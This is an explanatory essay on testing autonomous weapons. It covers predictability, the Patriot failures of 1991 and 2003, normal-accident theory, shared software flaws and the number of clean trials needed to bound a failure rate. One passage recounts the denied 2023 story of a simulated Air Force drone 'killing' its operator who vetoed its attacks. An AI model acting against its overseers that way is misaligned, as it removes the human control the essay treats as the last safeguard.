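# Testing and Predicting Autonomous Fighting Robots

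## What is a fighting robot, and what does it mean to predict one?

A fighting robot is an armed machine that, once a person activates it, can select and attack targets without further human action. Some fly, some drive, and some are mounted on ships. Official texts call it an autonomous weapon system. The usual wording, from a US directive quoted in the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), is that the weapon "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Navies have had guns that fit this description since about 1980. Since 2013 governments have discussed the newer machines under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on arms with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects.

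A commander who sends out a fighting robot cannot approve each shot, so must rely on what people learned about the machine beforehand. Most of that knowledge comes from tests, which cover only a small part of what the machine may meet in combat.

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, though he would update the Pentagon's wording rather than replace it. In *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) group the competing definitions by whether they focus on the technology inside the machine, the role left to the human, or the tasks the machine carries out alone. The US definition is mostly of the last kind, because it specifies two tasks, selecting and attacking targets. It doesn't require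 sophisticated technology, so even a crude device can qualify. If a person picks every target, the machine doesn't qualify, however sophisticated it is.

### The border with remote control

With a remote-controlled weapon, a person watches the video, picks the target and fires, so the attack stops if the radio link fails. A fighting robot can keep attacking without a link, though some real machines fit both descriptions.

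The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that many navies mount on their ships as a last defence against missiles. Its radar detects fast objects, and its computer works out which are heading for the ship. In automatic mode, the gun then fires at those objects by itself, though sailors supervise it and can stop it. It is a fighting robot only in this mode, because otherwise the crew decides when to fire. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found that most existing weapons able to attack on their own were defensive ones like this. Their users meant them to fire autonomously only where a human would be too slow.

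A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until a target turns up, then dives into it. Some models send video to an operator, who chooses the target. Others, such as Israel's Harpy, home in on radar transmitters and can dive without anyone's approval. Boulanin and Verbruggen knew of no other type of offensive weapon that could find and attack targets by itself, and people still set the flying time, area and category of target for these in advance. Their survey is nine years old, so it is better evidence of how the technology began than of what armies have now.

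A drone that homes on a target after losing its radio link is harder to classify. Suppose a pilot flies a small drone towards a truck, marks the truck on the screen, and then loses the signal to enemy jamming. Software on board follows the image of the truck and steers the drone into it. Under the US directive this is a *semi-autonomous* weapon, one intended to attack only targets that an operator has selected. Now suppose the truck passes behind some trees and the software picks up a different vehicle on the far side. If the designers wrote the software to search for a new target, the drone is a fighting robot for the last few seconds of its flight. If the tracker switched vehicles by mistake, the people in the second vehicle are in the same danger, but the drone still counts as semi-autonomous because the definition depends on what the weapon is *intended* to do.

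A machine can be autonomous in one task and remote-controlled in another. For example, a tracked vehicle with a machine gun may drive itself along a road while a distant soldier aims the gun by video. It becomes a fighting robot when it is allowed to fire by itself at anything person-shaped inside a marked sector, not merely when it drives itself. The Department of Defense describes three arrangements: a human approves each action ("in the loop"), a human watches and steps in when necessary ("on the loop"), or no human oversees the machine ("out of the loop"). A machine may move between these arrangements during one mission, so testers also have to try the handovers, including the case where the human who should step in is absent.

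### From sensor to shot

Military writers describe what a fighting robot does as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. In a weapon, these steps are sensing, classifying, deciding and firing.

Sensing turns the scene into numbers, such as the brightness of each point in a camera image or the strength and delay of a radar echo. Classifying attaches a label to some part of those numbers ("tank", "person", "nothing of interest"), usually with a score for how strongly the data fit the label. In the deciding step, a program checks the label, score and position against the conditions for an attack, such as whether the object is inside the permitted area and whether the score is above the threshold. If every condition holds, the program aims and fires the weapon. The loop then repeats with new sensor data, often many times a second.

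"Deciding" is used here as engineers' shorthand for a program computing an output that fires the gun. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) objects to the word, arguing that machines cannot be said to decide, choose or act at all.

Designers build these steps with either hand-written rules or neural networks. A hand-written rule might be "open fire if an object approaches faster than a set speed and its path leads within a set distance of the ship." Another programmer can read and check that rule. A neural network is a program containing many adjustable numbers. Engineers feed it labelled examples, and a training procedure changes the numbers until the network's outputs match the labels. The finished network has no line stating what a tank looks like that a programmer could read and check.

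Networks are most useful in the classifying step, since nobody can write rules for how a truck looks from every angle, in every light and half covered by a net. Rules suit the limits of area and time, the threshold for firing and much of the control of the gun. The Pentagon's guidebook describes a similar split in an unarmed self-driving ground vehicle. A trained component processes its camera video, a rule-based program might choose the route, and another component combines their outputs to brake and steer. The guidebook adds that a machine can be autonomous without any trained component, as the older weapons were. In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen still called machine learning in weapons experimental. They also found that automatic target recognition, which dates from the 1970s, got rapidly worse in cluttered surroundings and bad weather, so trouble with unfamiliar scenes did not begin with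 neural networks.

The steps depend on one another, so a correct rule can still lead to a wrong attack if the label is wrong. If the rule is "attack only tanks" and the network has labelled a bus as a tank, the robot follows the rule as written and attacks the bus. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition* similarly argues that if an autonomous weapon relies on an opaque component, one whose workings people cannot follow, to identify targets, it may make mistaken attacks that nobody could have foreseen. Spazian and colleagues therefore advise people to look at the whole machine, including its sensors, moving parts and controls, rather than treat the AI inside it as the weapon.

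### How a weapon passes through testing

*Verification* is checking that a system meets its written specification. *Validation* is checking that a system that meets its specification also does what its users need. Suppose the specification requires a robot to detect a tank two kilometres away in daylight, and the robot does. It passes verification. But if the troops who receive it fight mostly at dusk, among burnt-out tanks, and the robot keeps shooting at the wrecks, it fails validation even though it still meets its specification.

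The company that builds the weapon tests it first. Its engineers test the parts separately, for example by running the classifying network on thousands of stored images and counting the correct labels. Then they put the parts together and test again, because some faults appear only when the parts interact. The Department of Defense compares this to testing an aircraft's flight controls, which engineers test separately before installation and continue to evaluate once the whole aircraft is flying.

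The next stage is *developmental testing*, in which government test teams look for faults and compare the system with its specification, in simulation, in the laboratory and on the range. Much of this is verification. The stage after that is *operational testing*, which is mainly validation. Ordinary troops use the weapon against a simulated enemy, and the testers judge whether it works in its military role. Both stages can include field tests, which are trials of the complete system outdoors under conditions meant to resemble its use. Testing continues after the armed forces accept the weapon, because its software keeps changing.

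Testers measure different things at different stages. For a component, they measure *performance*, such as the share of images it labels correctly. For the complete machine, they measure *effectiveness*, meaning whether it did its job in a mission with people around it. High performance does not guarantee effectiveness. The Pentagon would also like to replace the separate stages with overlapping ones, so that operational testers join early and developmental testers stay on late. When software changes every few weeks, a strict sequence would often end with a verdict on a version that the developers had already replaced.

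For most equipment the sequence works fairly well. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon, calls it the normal approach for any kind of system, but also says it "cannot possibly" cover every decision context that an autonomous system could face. Whether an autonomous machine is dependable depends on how it interprets sensor data, models its surroundings, weighs the mission's goals and chooses what to do. In some designs the machine also modifies its own logic after it enters service. All of these vary with the situation, so a good result in one situation is only partial evidence about the next.

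### Reliable, foreseeable, predictable

People who call a weapon "predictable" may mean any of several things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

*Reliability* is the probability that a system performs as required for a stated time under stated conditions. Testers can estimate it by counting trials and successes, without understanding how the machine works.

Whether the makers can predict the machine's *output for a given input* is a separate question. With a hand-written rule, they can usually work out the output on paper. With a neural network, they can run an image to see how the network labels it, and a network that has stopped learning will normally give the same answer every time. But they mostly cannot tell in advance how it will label an image they have never run, and a moving camera never produces the same image twice. Results from similar images help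 less than one would hope, because, as *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) warns, small changes in the input may produce chaotic changes in the output.

A commander also needs to foresee the weapon's *effects in a real place*. The makers of an old-fashioned landmine know that it will explode when enough weight presses on its plate, and it may do so very reliably. But the officer who lays it cannot know whether a soldier or a farmer will step on it next month.

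*The Black Box, Unlocked*, a UNIDIR study (Holland Michel, 2020), is built around the distinction between technical and operational predictability. Technical predictability is the degree to which a system performs its task as consistently in use as it did in testing or on its training data. Operational predictability is the degree to which people can anticipate the system's individual actions once it is deployed. A machine can be technically predictable and still lack much operational predictability. For example, a drone that maps unknown tunnels without error will still take turns its operator did not expect, because nobody knew the layout beforehand. Any autonomous machine has some operational unpredictability, even if it never malfunctions, because people use such machines where they cannot script every move.

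UNIDIR's later summary of the study adds that predictability is neither static nor universally measurable. It depends on the surroundings and on how well the person in charge understands the system. The engineer who built a robot may predict its behavior quite well on a desert range, while a sergeant who received it last week cannot do so in a town. The ethicist Wendell Wallach wrote in the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies' *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* that predictability comes in degrees, which a probability could in theory represent, but he ties the term to the task limits for which designers built the system. The two views are compatible if every such probability is given with its conditions, such as the place, season and enemy, without which it would mean very little.

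A high average score can hide poor performance in the conditions a commander cares about. Suppose testers show a robot 1,000 scenes and ask whether each contains an enemy vehicle. The robot is right in all 950 scenes on open ground, but in only 30 of the 50 scenes among houses. Its overall score is 98 per cent, which might reassure a commander about to send it into a village, but the relevant figure is the 60 per cent it scored among houses. The commander can know that figure only if the testers included such scenes and recorded the results separately. If the village has something that no test scene contained, the tests provide no figure for it.

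Something similar has happened in a public demonstration, though not in battle. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes an October 2020 video in which an executive of a military sensor company boasted that a targeting algorithm could tell military from civilian vehicles. In the same video, the algorithm marked a person walking in a parking lot and a tree as identical targets. One error in a sales video doesn't show how often the algorithm erred, and it may have classified vehicles very well. But the audience could not have predicted from its performance on vehicles what it would do with a tree. Soldiers can watch for errors that testing has revealed, but they have no reason to look for one that never appeared in testing, such as an infrared sensor registering a cluster of hot radiators as a group of people.

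More testing would shrink this blind area but probably could not eliminate it. David Harel and his co-authors (2020) argue that autonomous systems will always run into events that their designers did not consider, because people keep inventing new things, users take the systems to all sorts of places, and several overlooked events may happen at once. Their argument is about autonomous systems in general. In war, there is also an opponent looking for situations that the designers missed. *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), a second UNIDIR study, calls the resulting failures both inevitable and impossible to anticipate, meaning that people can be sure some will happen but cannot say which. Armies field these machines anyway, which raises the question of what anyone can reasonably believe about a robot that nobody has tested in most of the situations it will meet.

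## Is unpredictable behaviour in combat just another software bug?

A *bug*, in the strict sense, is a mistake in a program that makes it depart from its specification. Engineers find the mistake, correct it and release a new version, and users put up with the trouble until then. If all of a fighting robot's unpredictable behaviour comes from bugs, its makers can expect to reduce it the same way. Some writers on military robots think the behaviour is a different problem, or at least a worse one.

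### The 2008 argument

In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Office of Naval Research, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) disputed what they saw as a common misconception that robots will do only what people have programmed them to do. They thought this belief dated from a time when one person could write and understand a whole program. Teams now write programs of millions of lines, and no member knows a whole program. Its parts may interact in ways that nobody expected or tested, so no individual can be certain what a given command will do.

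Complexity may also produce *emergent behaviour*, which arises from the interaction of parts and is not written into any one of them. Suppose one routine makes a robot drive towards loud noises and another makes it keep its distance from other robots. Ten such robots near an explosion may form a ring around it without being programmed to do so.

Robots that learn from experience can also behave unpredictably. Lin and colleagues doubt that anyone can predict what such a robot will learn, because designers who could predict it would have programmed it in. This argument proves a little less than it seems to, because engineers may be confident that a network will learn to recognise trucks even if they can't write a rule for recognising one. They can predict roughly what the network will learn but not the details, which may determine whom the robot shoots.

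Congress had set deadlines for making a third of deep-strike aircraft unmanned by 2010 and a third of ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. Lin and colleagues also warned that a "rush to market" raises the risk of inadequate design or programming. Even without a rush, they did not expect testing to catch every error, since users of commercial software routinely find errors that its makers missed before release.

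This leads to what the report calls the *first-generation problem*, which is that people won't know exactly what mistakes a new kind of robot will make until it has made them. A mistake in internet software annoys the first users until they receive a patch, but people may discover an armed robot's mistake when it kills someone. A remote off switch doesn't solve the problem, because the operator has no reason to use it until something has already gone wrong. The report concedes that, paradoxically, people may need the first deaths to determine the level of risk.

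Its main example is an accident in October 2007, when a semi-autonomous anti-aircraft gun of the South African army malfunctioned, killing nine friendly soldiers and wounding 14. Lin and colleagues don't say whether the fault lay in the software, the mechanism or the way soldiers handled the gun. A broken part could have caused the same deaths, so the accident is poor evidence for emergent behaviour. Their other military case is weaker still. Early reports in 2008 claimed that armed SWORDS ground robots in Iraq had aimed their guns at friendly soldiers without a command. Later reports denied this but acknowledged malfunctions during development.

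As a remedy, the 2008 report recommends long, realistic testing in stages, beginning in places without people. It would allow deployment once the tests indicated that the robot's mistakes were on average no worse than a typical human soldier's. It also predicts "errors or bugs" in the first generation that engineers can correct in the next. So its claim is that a robot's failures are harder to foresee than other bugs and that people die of them, not really that they are a different kind of thing. Two failures of the Patriot, a US Army missile system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, show more clearly how much the word "bug" covers.

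### Dhahran, 1991

During the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to fire at an Iraqi Scud missile. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by Congress's audit office, traced the failure to how the battery's computer kept time.

When a Patriot radar detects something that might be a Scud, the computer uses the object's velocity and the time of the last detection to predict where it should appear next. It then searches only that part of the sky. If it finds an object there, it treats the object as a Scud and keeps tracking it.

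The system's clock stored time as a whole number of tenths of a second. To make a prediction, the computer had to convert this count into seconds, and its registers held only 24 binary digits. One tenth has no exact value in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, so each tenth came out short by about a ten-millionth of a second. This error grew for as long as the system stayed on. After 8 hours the calculated time was wrong by 0.0275 seconds, which moved the search area by 55 metres. After about 20 hours the shift was 137 metres and the target lay outside the search area. After 100 hours the error was 0.3433 seconds and the shift was 687 metres.

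The Army knew about the drift before it led to any deaths. On 11 February 1991 it received Israeli data showing that the search area shifted by 20 per cent after 8 hours. It released a software correction on 16 February. On 21 February the Patriot office warned users about "very long run times" but didn't say how long that was, because officials presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. On 25 February the battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours. Its computer searched the wrong place for an incoming Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The corrected software arrived the next day. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock to zero.

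This was a bug in the ordinary sense. Engineers found the faulty calculation, worked out how large the error would be after any number of hours, and corrected it. But the error was dangerous only because the Army was using the system in a new way. The designers had expected a Patriot battery to move every few hours and to shoot at Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to twice the speed of sound. In Saudi Arabia, it stayed in one place for days, defending against missiles flying at about five times the speed of sound.

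*Machine Failing* (2024) uses Dhahran to illustrate a theory that such accidents result from how armed forces buy and develop software. If developers hear from soldiers only in the final tests, it is too late to change the basic design, and weaknesses that emerge in the field are harder to correct. The GAO's account gives this some support. American commanders had portable data recorders for their Patriots but did not use them because they feared causing a shutdown, while the Israelis used theirs and found the drift.

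### The shootdowns of 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, the crews engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of these missiles did any damage. The crews also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

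The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, dates this to 24 March, but the British accident summary quoted by The Register (2004) puts the flight on the night of 22–23 March. Three safeguards failed in turn:

1. The Patriot's software, which sorts radar tracks into types of aircraft and missile, classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile.
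2. The identification system should then have shown that the aircraft was friendly. A battery sends out a coded question, and equipment on a friendly aircraft answers automatically. This failed too.
3. The battery was in a mode that required a person to approve each shot. The operator accepted the computer's label and approved the launch.

Only the misclassification was much of a surprise. The Defense Science Board wrote that the identification system had performed just as poorly in many training exercises, and that it was puzzled why nobody had fixed it. The Board also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Some of the officers' skills in following other air traffic had atrophied because they had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, according to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*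 (2003). The battery could expect little outside help because poor links between air-defence units could leave it "very much alone".

The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, shot down on 2 April. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had kept Patriots on standby to prevent automatic firing. Scharre reports that a battery then falsely detected an incoming ballistic missile, probably because of electromagnetic interference, perhaps from other radars nearby. The operator brought the battery to "ready" to prepare for the missile. But the battery was in automatic-fire mode, so making it ready caused it to fire, and the operator either didn't know this or forgot it. The battery fired at the false target, and the interceptor hit the F/A-18. Army investigators never established why the interceptor hit the aircraft, but its seeker may have picked up the nearest real object.

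The program may have worked as intended on both occasions. The Board's published summary identifies no programming mistake comparable to the clock error, though the full report is classified and the Board admits that it often lacked the data to pin down exact causes. The summary does criticise the system as poorly matched to the war. Its operating procedure was largely automatic, as it would need to be under heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were some 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. A loose rule for classifying objects as missiles is far more dangerous when nearly everything in the air is friendly than when most of it is hostile.

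The Army's response also suggests that the problem went beyond software. The shootdowns made up two of 11 Patriot engagements, or 18 per cent. According to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, this rate led the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre to ask for a separate assessment of human performance. The Defense Science Board wanted changes to software, displays and training to give operators more control. Correcting only the software would have left crews with an identification system that didn't work and a habit of believing what was on the screen.

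### Missing specifications and learned behaviour

A program cannot depart from its specification in a case that the specification doesn't cover, and a fighting robot's specification has gaps in the cases that matter most. Lin and colleagues give the example of an instruction to minimise harm to civilians. To follow it, a robot may need a figure for how many civilian deaths are acceptable for one high-ranking enemy, and nobody has agreed on one. Without that figure in the specification, no choice the robot makes about how many deaths to accept would be a bug by the strict definition.

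Testing can miss failures in ordinary software too. In February 2007 a flight of F-22 fighters crossed the international date line over the Pacific and lost their navigation, their fuel systems and part of their communications at once. (Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, counts six aircraft, while Scharre counts eight.) The date line is well known, but testing had not revealed what the software would do there. Most people would call this a bug, and engineers fixed it quickly, partly because nobody disputed that the computers should have kept working. When a robot attacks someone in a doubtful case, people may know all the facts and still disagree about what it should have done.

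A robot can also follow its instructions while defeating their purpose. In a widely reported story from June 2023, a simulated US Air Force drone "killed" its operator for vetoing its attacks. The Air Force said no such simulation had taken place. Wood argues that if a real simulation had produced such a result, it would have been a problem for testers to find and fix, not a reason to abandon the project.

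When a robot's behaviour is learned, there may be no faulty line of code to find. Scharre describes a 2015 experiment in which neural networks were more than 99.6 per cent confident that images that looked to people like static or wavy lines showed animals or other objects. The networks were otherwise about as good as people at identifying objects. Testers can guess when people will misidentify things, such as at dusk or when a tank is hidden under a net, but they would not have thought to test the networks on static.

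A learned fault also has to be repaired differently from the clock error. After Dhahran, the GAO could print a table showing how far off the Patriot would be after 1, 8 or 100 hours, and could check the correction by calculation. Engineers who find that a network mistakes static for an animal can train it further on such images, but this changes many numbers at once and may alter its answers to other images, and they have no table showing which ones. Hand-written programs can baffle investigators too. Nobody could explain why the Patriot's interceptor hit the F/A-18 in 2003, although the system was not a neural network.

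### An enemy who looks for the fault

Most bugs appear when a user happens to do something unusual, but in war the enemy tries to make the unusual thing happen. Suppose a robot ignores trucks with a certain paint pattern, which only one truck in a million has. If the robot encounters trucks at random, the flaw hardly matters. But an enemy who discovers it will paint every truck that way, and the failure rate will rise from one in a million to nearly 100% without any change in the robot.

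Scharre distinguishes three ways to attack a robot. Hackers may break into its software, or an enemy may *spoof* it by sending it false data. In what he calls *behavioural hacking*, the enemy exploits the robot's predictable behaviour without tampering with its software or data. If a robot always stops for a person lying in the road, the enemy can stop a whole column with one dummy. Predictability is a weakness here because the enemy, like the commander, can predict what the robot will do.

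Civilian computers face deliberate attacks, just as fighting robots do. In 2015 two hackers showed that they could take control of the brakes, steering and transmission of certain cars on the road. Hostile attention makes a failure rate measured in friendly conditions a poor guide to the rate in combat. This is less of a problem for a bug like the clock error, because the clock would have drifted at the same rate whether or not Iraqi forces knew about it.

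### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the theory of *normal accidents* to explain disasters in which several small failures combine. He thought such accidents were bound to happen sooner or later in systems whose parts interact in ways too complex for anyone to foresee and are also *tightly coupled*. In a tightly coupled system, one failure leads to the next too quickly for people to step in.

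The standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. As Scharre retells it, a leaky seal let moisture into an unrelated system, shutting off two pumps that cooled the reactor. The emergency pumps came on, but a valve they needed had been left closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. A pressure valve then opened as designed but stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators discovered the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and 20 minutes. Each fault was minor, and a programmer would have found no bug to fix.

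Scharre interprets the Patriot shootdowns the same way, and adds that even a very unlikely failure becomes likely with enough opportunities. The Defense Science Board made the same point about Iraq, where 41,000 allied flights and 60 Patriot units meant millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft. If a battery wrongly fired once per million observations, two million observations would produce two shootdowns on average.

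A fighting robot leaves fewer chances to stop such a chain. A person who must approve each shot can pause and notice that something is odd, though the operator who approved the shot at the Tornado did not. Robots on opposing sides may also react to each other faster than either side's officers can follow, and neither side can test against the other's software beforehand.

One weakness of the theory is that "sooner or later" gives no rate. Scharre himself says that people often cannot predict the rate accurately. A commander learns that an accident will come but not whether to expect it this week or in 50 years, and hardly any record of accidents could prove the theory wrong. The theory may also lead people to excuse failures they could have prevented. A defect that appears in many exercises and that nobody repairs is neglect, and Scharre agrees that the Army could have prevented both the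 identification failure and the operators' excessive trust. *Machine Failing* offers its account of software development as an alternative to Perrow's for a similar reason, because it directs attention to causes that the theory of normal accidents tends to overlook. If that account is right, armies can bring soldiers into the design work earlier and so prevent more of these accidents than Perrow's theory suggests.

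### A thousand copies of one flaw

Robots of the same type usually run the same software, so a flaw in one is probably a flaw in all of them. Scharre notes that human soldiers make mistakes constantly, but thousands of them are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at the same time.

Suppose an army sends out 1,000 robots on one day. If each robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking the wrong target, independently of the others, the expected number of failures is 1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1. Suppose instead that all the robots share one flaw, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the day's conditions will trigger it in every robot. The expected number is still 1/1,000 × 1,000 = 1, but now either all 1,000 robots attack the wrong target or none do.

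| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no robot fails | about 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance that ten or more fail | about 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | effectively zero | 1 in 1,000 |

If the robots fail independently, the army loses one or two on most days and gets used to it. If they all share a flaw, the army will probably see nothing wrong for years, until every robot attacks the wrong target on the same day. We would expect a fleet with a shared flaw to have a long clean record, so such a record offers little reassurance.

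Real fleets fall somewhere between the two. Every Patriot with the old software had the same clock error in 1991, but the error grew large only in batteries that stayed on too long. The F-22s failed together because they all crossed the date line on the same flight. The number of copies that fail at once depends on how many encounter the trigger at the same time, and an enemy who knows the trigger can expose all of them to it. An army could reduce the danger by dividing its robots among ten different programs. If each program had its own 1 in 1,000 flaw, the expected number of failures would still be one, but a single flaw could affect only 100 robots. This works only if the ten programming teams don't make the same mistakes.

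People are not always as varied as Scharre's contrast assumes. The Patriot crews had all learned to trust the screen, so a false label might have misled many of them in the same way. Still, an army can usually stop its soldiers after the first disaster. After the Tornado was lost, commanders ordered batteries onto standby. The crews could also physically reach the Patriot and disable it (Defense One, 2015). A robot far from its operators may keep attacking until it runs out of ammunition. A software "kill switch" helps only if the radio link works and the robot still responds to commands.

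Scharre defines a weapon's *damage potential* as the harm it could do before anyone can correct it. He compares three radar-homing weapons that might all use the same targeting program. A HARM missile, which a pilot fires at a known or likely radar, flies for about four and a half minutes. A Harpy loitering munition can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so it has far more opportunity to find a wrong target, but it can hit only one. An autonomous drone with several missiles could hit a wrong target with each of them. A software mistake that would cause a limited accident in a HARM could therefore cause a massacre in the drone.

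### A difference of degree?

These problems may be familiar to professional programmers, since large programs have always had gaps in their specifications, parts that nobody fully understands, hostile users and flaws that every copy shares. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases reduced to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines, so even the lowest rate would leave about 2,000 errors. Emergent failures also occur in computer systems other than robots. Lin and colleagues mention the North American blackout of 2003, in which a fallen tree set off a series of computer-initiated shutdowns that cut off power to tens of millions of people.

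If engineers call the F-22 failure a bug, although testing missed it and every aircraft in the flight failed together, it is hard, on this view, to see why the same pattern in a robot should need a new name. A new name might also encourage manufacturers to describe careless work as mysterious and unavoidable, when the South African gun may have had a broken part and the Patriot's identification system was already known to be bad. Software engineers have methods for dealing with rare failures, and armies would be foolish to ignore these methods just because a machine contains a neural network.

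This objection seems right about the causes of unpredictable behaviour. All five proposed differences exist to some degree in ordinary software, and only the difficulty of tracing and repairing learned behaviour is close to new. That difficulty is not unique to weapons, since a civilian car may use the same kind of network. Scharre does write of a "qualitatively different" risk, but he is comparing autonomous weapons with weapons that need a person's approval for each target. His argument depends on who can stop the machine, and would hold even if every failure were a plain coding error.

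But a difference of degree can be enough to make the usual routine of releasing software and patching it later unsuitable. That routine works when failures come a few at a time, someone notices them, and the harm in the meantime is bearable. At Dhahran the fault was simple, the Army knew about it two weeks in advance, and the engineers had already written the correction, but it still arrived a day late. Engineers have less information to work with when a robot's fault is learned, and an enemy who finds the fault first will not report it.

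Lin and colleagues proposed that a robot is fit to deploy when its mistakes are on average no worse than a typical soldier's. This standard doesn't distinguish between the two imaginary fleets, because both average one wrongful attack a day. If human soldiers did slightly worse than that, both fleets would meet the standard, including the one with a 1 in 1,000 chance each day that all its robots will attack the wrong targets together.

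## How many trials would it take to trust one?

It is much easier to set a standard that a robot should attack the wrong target no more than once in 1,000 missions than to find out whether the robot meets it. Testers can't try every situation, so they test a sample and use the results to estimate how the robot would perform in the rest. The calculation is simple, but it requires many trials, and a crew has to set up and watch each one.

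### Counting the combinations

If 20 conditions might change a robot's behaviour, and each has only two settings, such as day or night, dry or wet, jamming or no jamming, and civilians nearby or none, there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 combinations, because each added condition doubles the number. A crew running one trial every ten minutes around the clock would need almost 20 years to try each combination once.

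Most real conditions have more than two settings. With three settings each, the same 20 conditions give about 3.5 billion combinations. Timing matters too, since a truck that drives behind a wall just before the robot classifies it is a different case from one that does so just after. The enemy also makes choices throughout a mission. If enemy soldiers can move or stay still at each of ten moments, their choices multiply the original million combinations by 1,024, and the crew would need more than 20,000 years to run them all.

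No tester attempts this. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes selectivity as intrinsic to testing, because a test can show that a fault is present but not that all faults are absent. To select cases, testers can sort the possible inputs into classes that should each produce one kind of behaviour, then try one member of each class and a few cases on the borders between classes. This works well for a rule such as "fire only at objects faster than 300 metres per second", because anyone can see where the border is. With a neural network, testers can't see the borders, and two trucks that look alike to a person may fall on opposite sides of one.

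### What a clean record shows

Testers first define what counts as a failure, such as attacking the wrong object. If the trials are independent and the robot fails each one with probability p, it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n.

A robot with p = 1 in 100 would pass ten trials in a row about 90% of the time, so ten clean trials are little evidence against that failure rate. It would pass 299 in a row slightly less than 5% of the time. After 299 clean trials, either p is below 1 in 100 or the testers have had luck that would occur less than one time in 20. Statisticians describe this result as 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 100.

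For any other bound p, testers need enough trials to make (1 − p)^n at most 0.05, which means n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, they need roughly 3/p trials.

| Failure probability to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at ten trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 30 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 300 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | just over 8 years |

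These numbers assume no failures. If one failure occurs, testers need about 4,740 trials to support a bound of 1 in 1,000, because they must rule out having seen one failure or fewer by luck. Thirty trials without a failure would make an impressive demonstration, but they leave a bound of 9.5%, so the robot might still fail almost one time in ten.

Passing at 95% confidence does not mean a robot has a 95% chance of being good enough. An army that tests many bad designs will probably accept some of them. If 20 manufacturers each submit a robot that fails once in 100 trials on average, we would expect about one to get through 299 trials without a failure.

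### Airliners and driverless cars

Civil aviation sets much stricter standards than 1 in 1,000. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a flight computer that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The paper assumes that each input has the same small chance of causing a failure, independently of the others. A computer that just met this standard would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, a tester would wait an average of 114 years to see the first failure.

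Repairing the faults that testing reveals brings diminishing returns, because the common faults show up first and the rare ones remain. In data that Butler and Finelli took from an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Extending this trend, they calculated that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the airliner standard, and that the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports a similar pattern in tests of a command and control system. Between the system's 40th and 130th failures, the total test time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

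Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that if a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, someone who knows nothing else about it should give it an even chance of running for another 1,000 hours without failing.

Having several teams write separate programs and letting the programs vote does not shorten the testing, because separate teams make some of the same mistakes. If each of three programs failed once in a million runs, independently of the others, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. Testers therefore have to measure how often the programs fail together, which takes as long as testing a single program to the same standard.

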